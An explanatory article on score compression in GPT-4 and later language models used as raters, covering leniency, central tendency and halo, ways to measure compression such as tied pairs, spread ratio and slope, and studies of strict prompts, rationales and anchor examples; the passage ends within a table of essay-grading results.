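# Score compression in GPT-4 used as a rater: why ratings bunch near the top, and whether rationales and anchor examples fix it

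## How a language model rates, and what compressed scores are

Score compression is a fault in a set of ratings in which the scores vary much less than the quality of the items. In a typical case, a language model scores fifty essays of very mixed quality from 1 to 10 and gives almost all of them an 8 or a 9. A rater is the model or person that assigns the scores (papers on language models often say "judge"). An item is one thing to score, such as an essay or a summary, and a dimension is one quality that is scored separately, such as coherence.

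Using language models as raters became more common after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In *Using LLMs for Evaluation*, Wolfe lists it alongside human evaluation as one of the most widely used ways to assess language models. A new rating task needs little more than a new prompt. Users soon complained that the scores were high and close together. It became common for prompts to ask for a rationale (a written justification of each score) or to include anchor examples (sample items with the scores they deserve, often one low, one medium and one high). Either addition can widen the range of scores without making the model better at telling good items from bad.

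### From the prompt to a number

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) presents one of the early rating prompts for GPT-4. The version for news summaries contains a description of the task, a definition of one dimension with its scale (coherence, 1 to 5), and a list of evaluation steps that the model drafted. The article and the summary follow, and the prompt ends with a form containing the dimension's name and a blank.

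The model fills the blank the way it writes any other text, one token (a word, a piece of a word or a number) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. At the blank, nearly all the probability normally falls on the numbers of the scale, and these probabilities are the item's score distribution. The software then picks one token according to a setting called temperature. At zero it takes the most probable token, and at higher settings it draws at random, so less probable scores sometimes come out. The user sees only the chosen token. If the user asks for a rationale first, the model writes it before the score, and the score probabilities then depend on the rationale too.

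A good deal of information disappears when one token stands in for the whole distribution. Liu and colleagues recover it with the expected score, the sum of each possible score times its probability:

expected score = p(s₁) × s₁ + p(s₂) × s₂ + … + p(sₙ) × sₙ

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on the scale and p(s) is the probability that the model gives to score s. Take two essays on a scale of 1 to 10, with invented probabilities:

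| | p(7) | p(8) | p(9) | Printed score at temperature 0 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 8 | 7.80 |
| Essay B | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8 | 8.35 |

The model prints "8" for both essays, but it gives 7 a higher probability than 9 for essay A, and 9 a higher probability than 7 for essay B. Raising the temperature does not reliably reveal this difference. At temperature 1, the software draws scores with exactly these probabilities. If it draws one score for each essay, B scores higher about 52 per cent of the time, the two tie 39 per cent of the time, and A scores higher 9 per cent of the time.

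Liu and colleagues introduced the expected score to address two problems with the printed scores. On some tasks one digit dominated, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. The models also mostly printed whole numbers, even when the prompt asked for decimals, which produced many ties. GPT-4's token probabilities were not available to users at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 scores for each item at temperature 1 and used the frequency of each score to estimate its probability.

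The score distribution for one item differs from the spread across items, which is how much the final scores vary from one item to another. A model can put 99 per cent of its probability on 3 for a bad essay and 99 per cent on 9 for a good one, so each distribution is narrow but the spread is wide. A model that gives every essay the same broad distribution from 5 to 9 will, at a high temperature, produce scores that differ only by chance. Averaging repeated runs removes this random variation, but the averages still won't separate good essays from bad ones. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score up to 2,377 student essays at least three times each, and found that repetition made a model's scores more stable but did not bring them up to human accuracy.

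### Leniency, compression, central tendency and halo

Educational measurement had names for raters' faults long before language models. Sunkavalli traces these names to work such as Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980). Three of these faults appear in scores on a single dimension. The table gives invented scores for five essays.

| Rater | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Essay 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
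| Reference | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Lenient | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Compressed near the top | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Central tendency | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A rater is lenient if its scores are higher on average than a reference rater's, and severe if they are lower. The lenient rater in the table adds a point to every score, which changes neither the order of the essays nor the rater's discrimination, its ability to give better items higher scores than worse ones. In *Event-level Knowledge Editing* (2024), GPT-4 gave 120 model answers an average of 4.34, while one of the paper's authors gave them 4.15. The two still ordered the answers similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.744 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation).

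A shift of this kind causes errors for anyone who uses the scores as absolute quantities, for instance by comparing them with a pass mark. The 12 models in Sunkavalli's study differed in average severity by as much as 219 points on a 0 to 1000 scale for Brazilian essays, although their correlations with human scores all lay between .47 and .56. In the worst case, the shift produced a false-fail share of 56 per cent at a pass mark, and calibration against human-scored essays cut that to 10 per cent. Because a shift is a single quantity, a user can estimate it and subtract it. *Rating the Raters* (2026) estimates it with a many-facet Rasch model, which places items and raters on a common scale and gives each rater a single number for severity. A single number can't describe compression, which would appear in this type of model as a poor fit between the ratings and the model.

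Compression does more harm. The compressed rater in the table ties four of the ten possible pairs of essays, including one pair that deserves a 3 and a 6. Where two scores differ, the gap is small enough for noise to reverse their order. Suppose two essays deserve a 6 and an 8, and each score, before rounding, has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation σ of half a point. The chance of ordering them correctly is Φ(d / (σ√2)), where d is the gap between the scores without error and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the full gap of two points, the chance is 99.8 per cent. If compression shrinks the gap to 0.4 and the error stays the same, the chance drops to about 71 per cent. Multiplying all the scores by five afterwards restores the gap but also multiplies the error by five, so the chance stays at about 71 per cent.

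*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 models as raters on 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The preferred responses nearly always scored high, often above 8 out of 10, and the rejected ones scored only slightly lower. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 70B gave the preferred response a strictly higher score in 50.1 per cent of cases, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9 per cent. These figures count ties as failures, so they don't mean that the raters usually preferred the wrong response.

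Leniency can compress scores when the scale has a maximum. On a 10-point scale, a rater that adds two points to everything has to give a 10 to both an essay that deserves an 8 and one that deserves a 9, so their scores no longer differ.

Central tendency is compression towards the middle of the scale. Liu and colleagues observed an example, in which 3 was the dominant score. Central tendency does the same damage to the ranking as bunching near the top, but it is harder to notice because the average score may look reasonable.

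Halo occurs when a rater's overall impression of an item pulls its scores on several dimensions together. A rater with a strong halo may use the whole scale and rank items well overall, yet fail to show whether an essay is weak in argument or in style. High correlation between dimensions does not prove halo, because good writers tend to be good at several things. Hackl, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Is GPT-4 a reliable rater?*, found a correlation of 0.87 between GPT-4's ratings for style and for content. But when they gave the texts an unsuitable style, the style ratings fell and the content ratings did not, so GPT-4 could separate the two. Sunkavalli therefore counts as halo only the correlation beyond what real relationships between abilities explain, and found that asking for each dimension in a separate call halved this excess.

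### Complaints about high scores, and what prompts added

*Shepherd* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to rate, from 1 to 7, critiques that four language models had written of other models' answers. It reported that GPT-4 tended to rate everything highly and that the gaps between the four models had become small. Critiques by the model Alpaca, for example, averaged 4.69 from GPT-4 and 2.91 from human raters. The averages support the first finding much better than the second. From the lowest-rated model to the highest, the human averages span 1.68 points and GPT-4's span 1.56, so the difference between GPT-4 and the human raters is mostly leniency. Averages per model could still hide compression among the scores for individual critiques. The conditions also differed, since the human raters saw the competing critiques side by side and GPT-4 saw each one alone.

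In *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) called GPT-4's scores "overly generous", even though their prompt asked for a one-sentence reason before the score. In the most extreme case, GPT-4 gave all 100 summaries from one system a 5 out of 5 for factual consistency, so no correlation with the human scores could be computed. These identical scores are weak evidence of compression, because human experts had given the same summaries an average of 4.96, which left almost no difference in quality to detect. The coherence scores are better evidence that GPT-4 was generous, since it averaged 4.35 over all 12 systems while the experts averaged 3.35.

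Some rating prompts ask for a rationale or include scored examples. In *CriticEval* (2024), GPT-4 reasons in writing before it scores a critique from 1 to 10, and the prompt includes a human-written critique with a fixed score of 8 for comparison. *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-Shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring* (2024) varied the number and order of low-, medium- and high-scoring essays in prompts for GPT models. A model can also write the examples, as in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), which includes a prompt that tells a model to write three responses worth roughly 2–3, 5–6 and 8–9.

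Papers sometimes give reasons other than compression for such additions. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) inserts a scored example to make ratings more consistent across queries, on the grounds that a rater's scores depend on what else it has seen. That sensitivity can also produce an anchoring effect, an unwanted pull towards a number the rater has just read. *LegalScope* (2026) does cite a ceiling effect, but as a reason to revise its rubric, the written scoring guide. Its first checklist let too many answers reach the top score, a stricter regrade penalised ordinary omissions too heavily, and a third version kept a high standard for the top score but dropped some of the caps.

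Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review*, combined rationales with anchor examples. They had OpenAI models score about 1,200 applicants' statements for a research programme at Purdue University on six dimensions, each from 0 to 3. The models had to give a rationale for every score, with good points, bad points and excerpts from the statement. The anchor examples were about three statements at each of three levels, scored by the programme's coordinator. The team adjusted the prompt until the model reproduced the coordinator's scores for these examples, which is little evidence of how well it would score new statements. Aggarwal and colleagues report that the examples brought the model closer to human raters, but they describe the comparison as informal, so this finding is best treated as an impression from development work.

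### The same remedies for human raters

Human raters used rationales and anchor examples before language models did. Behaviourally anchored rating scales, which Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall introduced in 1963, tie points on a scale to descriptions of concrete behaviour, so that a 3 means roughly the same thing to every rater. Essay examiners practise on benchmark scripts with agreed scores before they mark alone, and reviewers of papers and grant applications routinely have to justify their ratings in writing.

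Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback*, applied the older method directly to a language model. They had GPT-4o, a later relative of GPT-4, rate 4,210 remarks by surgeons to their trainees on six dimensions, using a five-point scale with behavioural anchors. Two human raters trained on 30 remarks and then scored another 30 with the same scales. Agreement between GPT-4o and the human raters ranged from 0.54 to 0.79 across the dimensions (weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement), similar to the 0.44 to 0.79 between the two humans. These figures don't isolate the effect of the anchors. Unlike a trained examiner, who retains the training from one script to the next and can argue about a disputed mark, a model usually starts afresh with every call and has only the prompt to go on.

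Newer models have since replaced GPT-4, and the same question applies to them. *SGHA* (2026) used a panel of five raters that included GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, gave them all the same score anchors, and checked each on examples of varied quality before scoring began. Aggarwal and colleagues found GPT-4o more lenient or more erratic with weak statements than the later GPT-5.2, which kept closer to the rubric. In Sunkavalli's study, all five comparisons between an older and a newer model showed a change in severity, the largest being 133 points out of 1000, so anyone who relies on a GPT-4 result has to repeat the measurement on the model that now does the rating.

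## How to measure compression in a set of ratings

A narrow range of scores is not evidence of compression if the items are similar in quality. For example, the 100 summaries were similar in factual consistency, and GPT-4 and the human experts both rated them at or near 5. To measure compression, a user needs items that differ in quality and human scores that show how much they differ.

### Choosing the items

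The items should cover the range of quality the rater will be given in use, plus a few that are plainly bad. If no bad items are available, the user can make some by damaging good ones. *BabelJudge* (2026) does this with simple edits, such as cutting off the last sentences, shuffling the sentence order, changing the numbers or padding the text with repeated sentences. Padding makes a text both longer and worse, so a rater that scores the padded version higher is rewarding length. The damage has to suit the dimension being rated. Shuffling, for example, ruins coherence but leaves the grammar of each sentence intact.

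*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) used pairs of good and bad items to screen raters. Apart from some formatting requirements, a model qualified if it never scored a bad item above its good partner, tied at most one pair and gave the good items a higher average score. This test is easy to pass, since a rater that gives every good item a 9 and every bad one an 8 would qualify. *MAWILE* (2026) presents a tool that tests raters by deliberately changing prompts and items, and warns that such tests measure sensitivity. A rater can pass them all and still apply the wrong rubric.

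Plainly bad items also inflate agreement with humans, so it helps to compute every measure with and without them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four similar responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. Adding one deliberately unhelpful response per prompt raised the correlation to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the similar responses apart.

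### The measures, in order

The first step is to plot the scores. A bar chart shows how many items received each score, and a scatter plot shows the rater's score for each item against the human score. On the scatter plot, leniency lifts the points above the diagonal, and compression flattens them towards a horizontal line. If the rater can't distinguish better items from worse ones, the points show no upward trend.

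Next, count the levels the rater used. In Landesberg's study GPT-5 had 101 whole numbers available and used about 20 of them. A single stray score adds a level, however, so the share of tied pairs is more informative:

share of tied pairs = number of pairs with equal scores / (n(n − 1) / 2)

Here n is the number of items. Some ties are unavoidable. If fifty items are spread evenly over a ten-point scale, 8 per cent of pairs tie, and on a five-point scale 18 per cent do. The human scores for the same items show how many ties to expect. GPT-5 gave the same score to both responses in 66.5 per cent of the pairs of similar responses, compared with 16.1 per cent in the reference scores.

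The third number is the spread ratio, the standard deviation of the rater's scores divided by that of the human scores:

spread ratio = SD(rater) / SD(humans)

A ratio of the model's standard deviation to the human raters' that is well below 1 suggests compression. The comparison is fair only if both sets contain the same kind of score, either single ratings or averages. Averaging several people's scores cancels some of their errors and shrinks the standard deviation, which makes a single run of the model look less compressed than it is. Random error also adds to the spread, so a rater that assigns scores at random can have a ratio of 1.

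Rank agreement therefore comes next. Spearman's correlation compares the two rankings directly. Kendall's τ_b, for which *DV-World* (2026) gives the formula, counts pairs and corrects for ties:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_r)(C + D + T_h))

C is the number of pairs that the rater and the humans put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. T_r is the number of pairs that only the rater ties, and T_h is the number that only the humans tie. The share of pairs the rater puts in the right order is easier to interpret, with each of its ties counted as half right, as if decided by a coin toss. When GPT-5 gave two similar responses different scores, it agreed with the reference 67.6 per cent of the time. With ties counted as half, the figure dropped to 55.2 per cent, barely better than chance.

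Rank agreement does not measure the size of the differences between scores. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a language model and a human put versions of computer code in a similar order (a Spearman correlation of 0.77), but the gap between raw and refined code was 2.8 times larger in the model's scores. One human and 20 pairs are too few to tell which of the two was further off. *BenGER* (2026) also reports the average distance between the rater's score and the human score, which captures leniency.

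*Exposía* (2026) notes that coefficients that correct for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, need careful interpretation when nearly all the scores are the same. Suppose two raters sort 100 essays into "high" and "low". They agree on 91 highs and one low, and each calls four essays low that the other calls high. They agree on 92 per cent of the essays, but kappa is only 0.16, because two raters who each call 95 per cent of essays high would agree on 90.5 per cent by chance. Neither the agreement rate nor kappa alone describes this pair of raters well.

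If the items have scores on several dimensions, the last step is to check for halo by correlating the dimensions with each other, separately in the rater's scores and, as a baseline, in the human scores. In Sunkavalli's Brazilian essays, the average correlation between the five dimensions ranged from .48 to .79 depending on the model, compared with .64 in the human scores. A low correlation can also result from compression, because a rater that gives nearly every essay an 8 for style leaves almost no variation to correlate with the other dimensions.

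### Three invented raters

In this invented example, eight items have human scores from 2 to 9, and three raters score them on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Rater A | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Rater B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Rater C | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

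The measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score (humans: 5.5) | 7.4 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Levels used (humans: 8) | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Tied pairs, out of 28 | 1 (4%) | 7 (25%) | 8 (29%) |
| Spread ratio | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Spearman correlation with humans | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Kendall's τ_b with humans | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Pairs in the right order, ties as half | 98% | 88% | 50% |
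| Slope on the human scores | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

Rater A is lenient by about two points and otherwise sound. Its only tie comes from the scale's upper limit. Raters B and C look almost the same, even in their spread ratio, so a user couldn't tell from their scores alone which one to keep. Compared with the human scores, B never puts two items in the wrong order, while C does so as often as it puts them in the right order.

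The difference matters when someone tries to repair the scores by stretching them. A simple method gives each rater the same mean and standard deviation as the humans:

new score = 5.5 + (old score − rater's mean) × SD(humans) / SD(rater)

For rater B, this turns 7, 8 and 9 into 2.9, 5.9 and 8.8. The items that humans scored 2, 3 and 4 now all get 2.9, and the two best items get 8.8. The average distance from the human scores is 0.65 points, compared with 1.38 if the user only subtracts B's leniency. The seven ties remain, because a formula that uses only the score can't separate two equal scores.

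Rescaling changes rater C's scores of 7, 8 and 9 to 2.3, 5.5 and 8.7. An item that humans gave a 3 now gets an 8.7, while the items they gave a 5 and a 6 both get a 2.3. The average distance from the human scores is 2.87 points, worse than the 2.13 after subtracting only C's leniency. Yet C's spread ratio is now exactly 1, the same as B's, and a bar chart of its scores looks normal.

Landesberg found much the same with real scores. Rescaling five models' scores with curves that keep the scores in the same order raised their correlation with the reference by about 23 per cent on average, but hardly changed how well they picked out the best response to a prompt.

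### The slope, and why noise lowers it

The last row of the table gives the slope of the straight line that best predicts the rater's score from the human score:

slope = covariance(rater, humans) / variance(humans) = r × spread ratio

In this formula, r is the Pearson correlation. When the human score rises by one point, rater B's score rises by about a third of a point. Pure leniency leaves the slope at 1, except where scores hit the top of the scale. A low slope can come from a small spread, a weak correlation or both. A rater with a spread ratio of 1 and a correlation of 0.32 would have the same slope as B, but stretching its scores would not help.

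Errors in the human scores lower the slope too. An essay with a very high human score probably owes part of it to a generous rater, so a perfect rater would score that essay a little lower. For essays with very low human scores the opposite holds, and the line flattens at both ends. If each human score is the item's true quality plus an independent error, then

expected slope = slope on true quality × V / (V + E)

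where V is the variance of true quality and E the variance of the errors. With V = 4 and E = 1, a perfect rater has a slope of 0.8.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) encountered this problem in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, which used 258 learners' essays that two people had scored from 1 to 5 on six traits. The raters were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and two settings of Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted score and writes no text. The slopes of the five raters' scores on the rounded average of the two human scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. The slope of one human's scores on the other's was 0.50.

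The gap is larger than it looks because, as Rao and Callison-Burch explain, the comparison favors the models. The human slope uses a single person's score as the reference, while the models' slopes use an average of two, which contains less error. If the two people's errors are independent and equally large, a slope of 0.50 means that half the variance of a single score is error. Averaging two scores halves the error variance, so an uncompressed rater should reach a slope of about 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67. Dividing the models' slopes by 0.67 shows that their scores rose by only about 0.44 to 0.66 points for each point of true quality. By this estimate, which ignores the rounding, the compression is well beyond what noise in the human scores would explain.

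These raters' scores were lower than the human scores as well as compressed. The rounded human scores were 4 or 5 in 36.3 per cent of cases, but no model gave a 4 or 5 in more than 4.2 per cent. Adding one level to every score from Jev's first setting raised its exact matches with the human scores from 13.4 to 50.4 per cent. The slope stayed the same, apart from the effect of scores already at the top, so exact agreement can rise substantially without reducing compression. On another dataset in the same study, giving every text the same score matched the human scores 60 per cent of the time, more often than any of the five raters did.

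Jev was better at ranking than at matching the human scores exactly. Its average rank correlation with those scores was 0.481, close to the 0.483 between the two humans, although this comparison also favours the model. Jev was more like rater B in the invented example than rater C.

Noise in the human scores can also make an uncompressed rater look compressed. Sunkavalli grouped the Brazilian essays by human score and found that the models scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the humans, on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of that pattern would appear even with an uncompressed rater, because the weakest group contains essays that a person happened to score too low. A second human score solves this problem. Sunkavalli grouped four sets of English essays by the first person's score and compared the models' scores with the second person's, whose errors had no influence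 on the grouping. Compression was clear in two sets, absent in one and reversed in the other, so a model that compresses scores on one task may not do so on another.

### Raters that use only part of the scale

Counting levels may reveal that a rater uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale, but it doesn't reveal what differences in quality those three scores stand for. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, can estimate this. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a version called the graded response model:

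P(score of k or higher) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k)))

θ is the quality of the item, on a scale where the average item is at about 0 and the standard deviation is about 1. β_k is a threshold, the quality at which the rater gives k or more half of the time. α describes how sharply the probability rises around the threshold.

Two hypothetical raters, both with α = 2, use only the scores 3, 4 and 5. The first has thresholds at −1 for a score of 4 and at 1 for a score of 5. It gives an average item a 4 with 76 per cent probability, and mostly gives weak items a 3 and strong items a 5. The second has thresholds at −2.5 and −2, and gives an average item a 5 with 98 per cent probability. The first rater can therefore sort items roughly by quality using three levels, while the second can only separate the very worst items from the rest.

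The statistical model can't estimate a threshold for a score that never occurs. A rater that uses all five levels has four thresholds and a rater that uses three has two, so comparing their α and β values directly is misleading. Choi and colleagues compare the estimates of θ instead. One score per item is too little to estimate θ, so they had each language model score every item with four versions of the prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms.

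This θ comes from a single model's scores, so it measures whatever that model responds to consistently, which need not be quality. Its scale is also roughly the same for every rater, so it doesn't show uniform compression, and the spread ratio is still needed. The estimates are more useful when compared with human scores. Choi and colleagues tested seven models and found that, for the coherence of summaries, θ rose steadily with the human score in all of them, though at different rates. That resembles rater B, and rescaling might help. For the visual quality of edited images, θ levelled off or fell as the human score rose, and the models' scores had almost no correlation with the human ones, which rescaling can't fix.

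### Reliability coefficients depend on the items

A reliability coefficient estimates the share of the variance in a set of scores that comes from real differences between the items. In its simplest form it is V / (V + E), where V is still the variance of true quality and E is now the variance of the rater's errors. If E is 1, reliability is 0.20 for a set of similar items with V = 0.25 and 0.90 for a varied set with V = 9, even though the rater is equally accurate on both.

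*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrated this with 210 short science answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which of ten listed statements each answer contained. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the correct verdicts. On the 180 answers with readable output, the model's verdicts had a KR-20, a common reliability coefficient for yes-or-no verdicts, of 0.5223. The correct verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.5231, so the model's low value is not evidence that it was a mediocre rater.

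Zhu then simulated raters with the model's error rate of 4.72 per cent and changed only how much the answers varied. KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 as a result. A simulated rater with 10 per cent errors had a KR-20 of 0.451 on one set of answers, and a rater with twice as many errors had 0.457 on a more varied set. Errors can also raise KR-20. If a model wrongly accepts several statements in the same answer, that answer looks better than the rest, and the false difference is counted as real variation between answers.

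Choi and colleagues treat a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to rate. Zhu objects that reliability also depends on the items being rated, which is a plausible objection to Choi and colleagues' weakest result. On the yes-or-no question of whether a chatbot's reply was understandable, all seven models had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53. If nearly all the replies were understandable, even an excellent rater would have low reliability.

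Zhu recommends computing any such coefficient on the correct scores as well, and reporting how much the items vary. Error rates show leniency more directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4 per cent of statements missing from an answer and rejected 0.1 per cent of those present, a clear leniency that cannot be inferred from a KR-20 of 0.52.

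## What GPT-4 and later models do with a rating scale

The best-known evidence that GPT-4 mainly uses the top of a scale comes from ratings of news summaries. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 rate summaries from 1 to 100 on coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The summaries came from SummEval, a public dataset in which experts scored 16 summaries of each of 100 articles. Most of the two models' 64,000 scores fell between 70 and 100. The most common scores were 90 and 95, with smaller peaks at other round numbers such as 75, 80 and 85. Scores like 92 were much rarer, and the models almost never gave a score below 60.

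Stureborg and colleagues tell the model in their published prompt to be "critical and careful" and to match expert ratings closely. They print only the version for a scale of 1 to 10. They present it as their general prompt, so the prompt for the longer scale probably included the same instructions, but they do not confirm this.

The 64,000 scores are weaker evidence of compression than they look. SummEval has 1,600 summaries and four dimensions, so many of the scores must be repeats for the same summary. The chart of the scores also combines the two models and omits the human scores, even though the experts also gave most summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency. Compression is clearer on the five-point scale, where GPT-4 never gave a 1 for coherence or fluency, although the experts did.

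When GPT-4 scored all four dimensions in one output, it often gave low consistency scores to summaries that the study's experts considered consistent.

### Longer scales, joint scores and familiar text

Stureborg and colleagues tried several scales to reduce ties. The table gives GPT-4's Kendall correlation with the experts, averaged over the four dimensions.

| Scale | One score, temperature 0 | Average of ten scores, temperature 1 |
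|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
| 1 to 5, with "weak" or "strong" | 0.369 | 0.373 |
| 1 to 5, in steps of a third | 0.413 | 0.392 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

The 10-point scale did best overall when scores were not averaged. The models used few of the values on the 100-point scale, which did slightly better than the 10-point scale for coherence (0.463 against 0.450) and much worse for relevance (0.339 against 0.462), so the best scale for one dimension may not suit another. Averaging ten scores helped the plain five-point scale and hurt the 10-point scale. Stureborg and colleagues suspect that the 10-point scale did worse because they also raised the temperature.

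Joint scoring produced the most extreme result in the study. When GPT-4 wrote all four scores in one output, its coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the experts' scores. The experts' figure is probably somewhat low because their consistency scores varied so little, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. Four nearly identical scores for every item may therefore reflect a single judgement. The order of the scores also had an effect, as GPT-3.5's coherence scores correlated better with the experts' when coherence came first (0.400) than when it came last (0.368).

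GPT-4 also gave higher scores to familiar-sounding text. Stureborg and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the words of a text. Summaries that GPT-4 scored 2 for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.15, compared with 5.34 for those it scored 5. The difference was much smaller for the experts' scores (6.80 against 6.36). The summaries GPT-4 scored 5 for coherence also came from more predictable articles than those it scored 2 (6.51 against 8.32), while the experts' scores showed almost no such difference. So part of the variation in GPT-4's scores came from something other than the quality of the summaries, and a wider spread of scores could include more of this variation.

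### High scores in several languages

*Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with human annotators on about 7,300 texts in English and eight other languages. A GPT-4-based application wrote the texts, and three annotators scored each one. Three of the five dimensions used a 0-to-2 scale: whether the text sounded right to a native speaker, the overall quality of its content, and how well it followed the instructions.

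Most of the texts were good, so the annotators usually gave a 2, and GPT-4 did too. But GPT-4 also almost never gave a 0 or a 1 when the annotators disagreed with each other, which happened in 26 per cent of cases for Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. Some of these 2s may have been right, since two annotators may have given a 2 and only one a 1, but Hada and colleagues also found that GPT-4 gave 2s to texts that the humans had scored lower.

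Agreement scores show the same pattern. On Japanese texts, the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.91 (weighted F1, where 1 is perfect agreement), and GPT-4's agreement with their majority score was 0.78. For English, the figures were 0.98 and 0.97. Hada and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the high agreement came from GPT-4's judgement and how much from a tendency to give high scores to texts that happened to deserve them.

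One of their tests avoids this problem. They shuffled 10 per cent of the words in each text and asked GPT-4 again whether the text sounded right to a native speaker. The shuffling did not lower GPT-4's scores for Chinese and Japanese texts written from a short prompt. Hada and colleagues suggest that flexible word order in the two languages may be partly responsible. But this much shuffling would normally leave errors that a native speaker notices, so GPT-4 seems to be poor at telling good text from bad, as well as lenient.

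When given more detailed score descriptions that listed possible reasons for each score, GPT-4 seemed to give high scores slightly less often, but its agreement with the annotators also fell slightly.

### Telling the model to be strict

An obvious response to high scores is to ask the model to be stricter. *Assessing the societal influence of academic research with ChatGPT* (2024), for example, tested ChatGPT on case studies in which British universities describe the effects of their research. ChatGPT was too generous under the default instructions, so the researchers wrote a stricter version.

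Overton's *LLM-as-a-Judge* reports a small test of a rater before and after a prompt change. Four models classified 400 texts as positive, neutral or negative and explained their choices. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, then scored the explanations on nine dimensions with five levels each. The original prompt already asked for "very critical" evaluations, and Overton added three lines telling the rater to be harsh but fair.

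The scores fell and their distributions widened. Averaged over the nine dimensions, the four models scored between 4.52 and 4.55 under the original prompt and between 4.30 and 4.39 under the harsh one. The gap between the highest and lowest model grew from 0.03 to 0.10, mostly because GPT-OSS-120B's average coherence score for its own explanations dropped from 4.86 to 3.63. The other models' coherence scores fell by about half a point or less. Relevance stayed at 4.99 or 5.00 for every model. Nobody scored the explanations by hand, so the wider distributions could reflect sharper judgement or just more severe and erratic scoring.

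*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) did compare a model's scores with human scores, though these came from one person. Gemma3 27b, an open-weight model from Google, scored 2,780 journal articles from 1 to 4 stars for research quality. In one run with an ordinary prompt, it gave 3 stars to 2,643 of them, or 95 per cent. A prompt that asked for the lowest plausible score produced lower scores, but their rank correlation with the human scores was also lower than for comparable prompts. Across more than 1.6 million requests, Gemma3 never gave a score of 1 star, which about 1 per cent of the articles deserved.

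In the same experiment, correlation with the human scores ranged from 0.176 to 0.279 across prompts with the same meaning but slightly different wording, such as "rate" in place of "score". A strict prompt also changes the wording, which alone could produce a difference of this size, so one comparison of a strict and a normal prompt is weak evidence that strictness matters.

### Essay grades near the average

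In *Large Language Models in Student Assessment*, Lundgren (2024) went further and told GPT-4 what spread of grades to produce. GPT-4 used four prompts to grade 60 master's essays in political science, which university teachers had graded from 1 to 7. The basic prompt described only the task and the scale. The second added written grading criteria, and the third added two graded essays instead of the criteria. The fourth combined all of this with instructions that grades should average around 5 with a standard deviation of 1.5 and that GPT-4 should not be afraid of low or high grades.

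The spread ratios and slopes in the table follow from Lundgren's figures and the formulas for the two measures.

| Grader | Mean | Standard deviation | Spread ratio | Pearson correlation with teachers | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 4.95 | 1.47 | | | |
| Basic prompt | 5.60 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Criteria | 5.03 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Two graded essays | 5.30 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
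| Everything | 5.17 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

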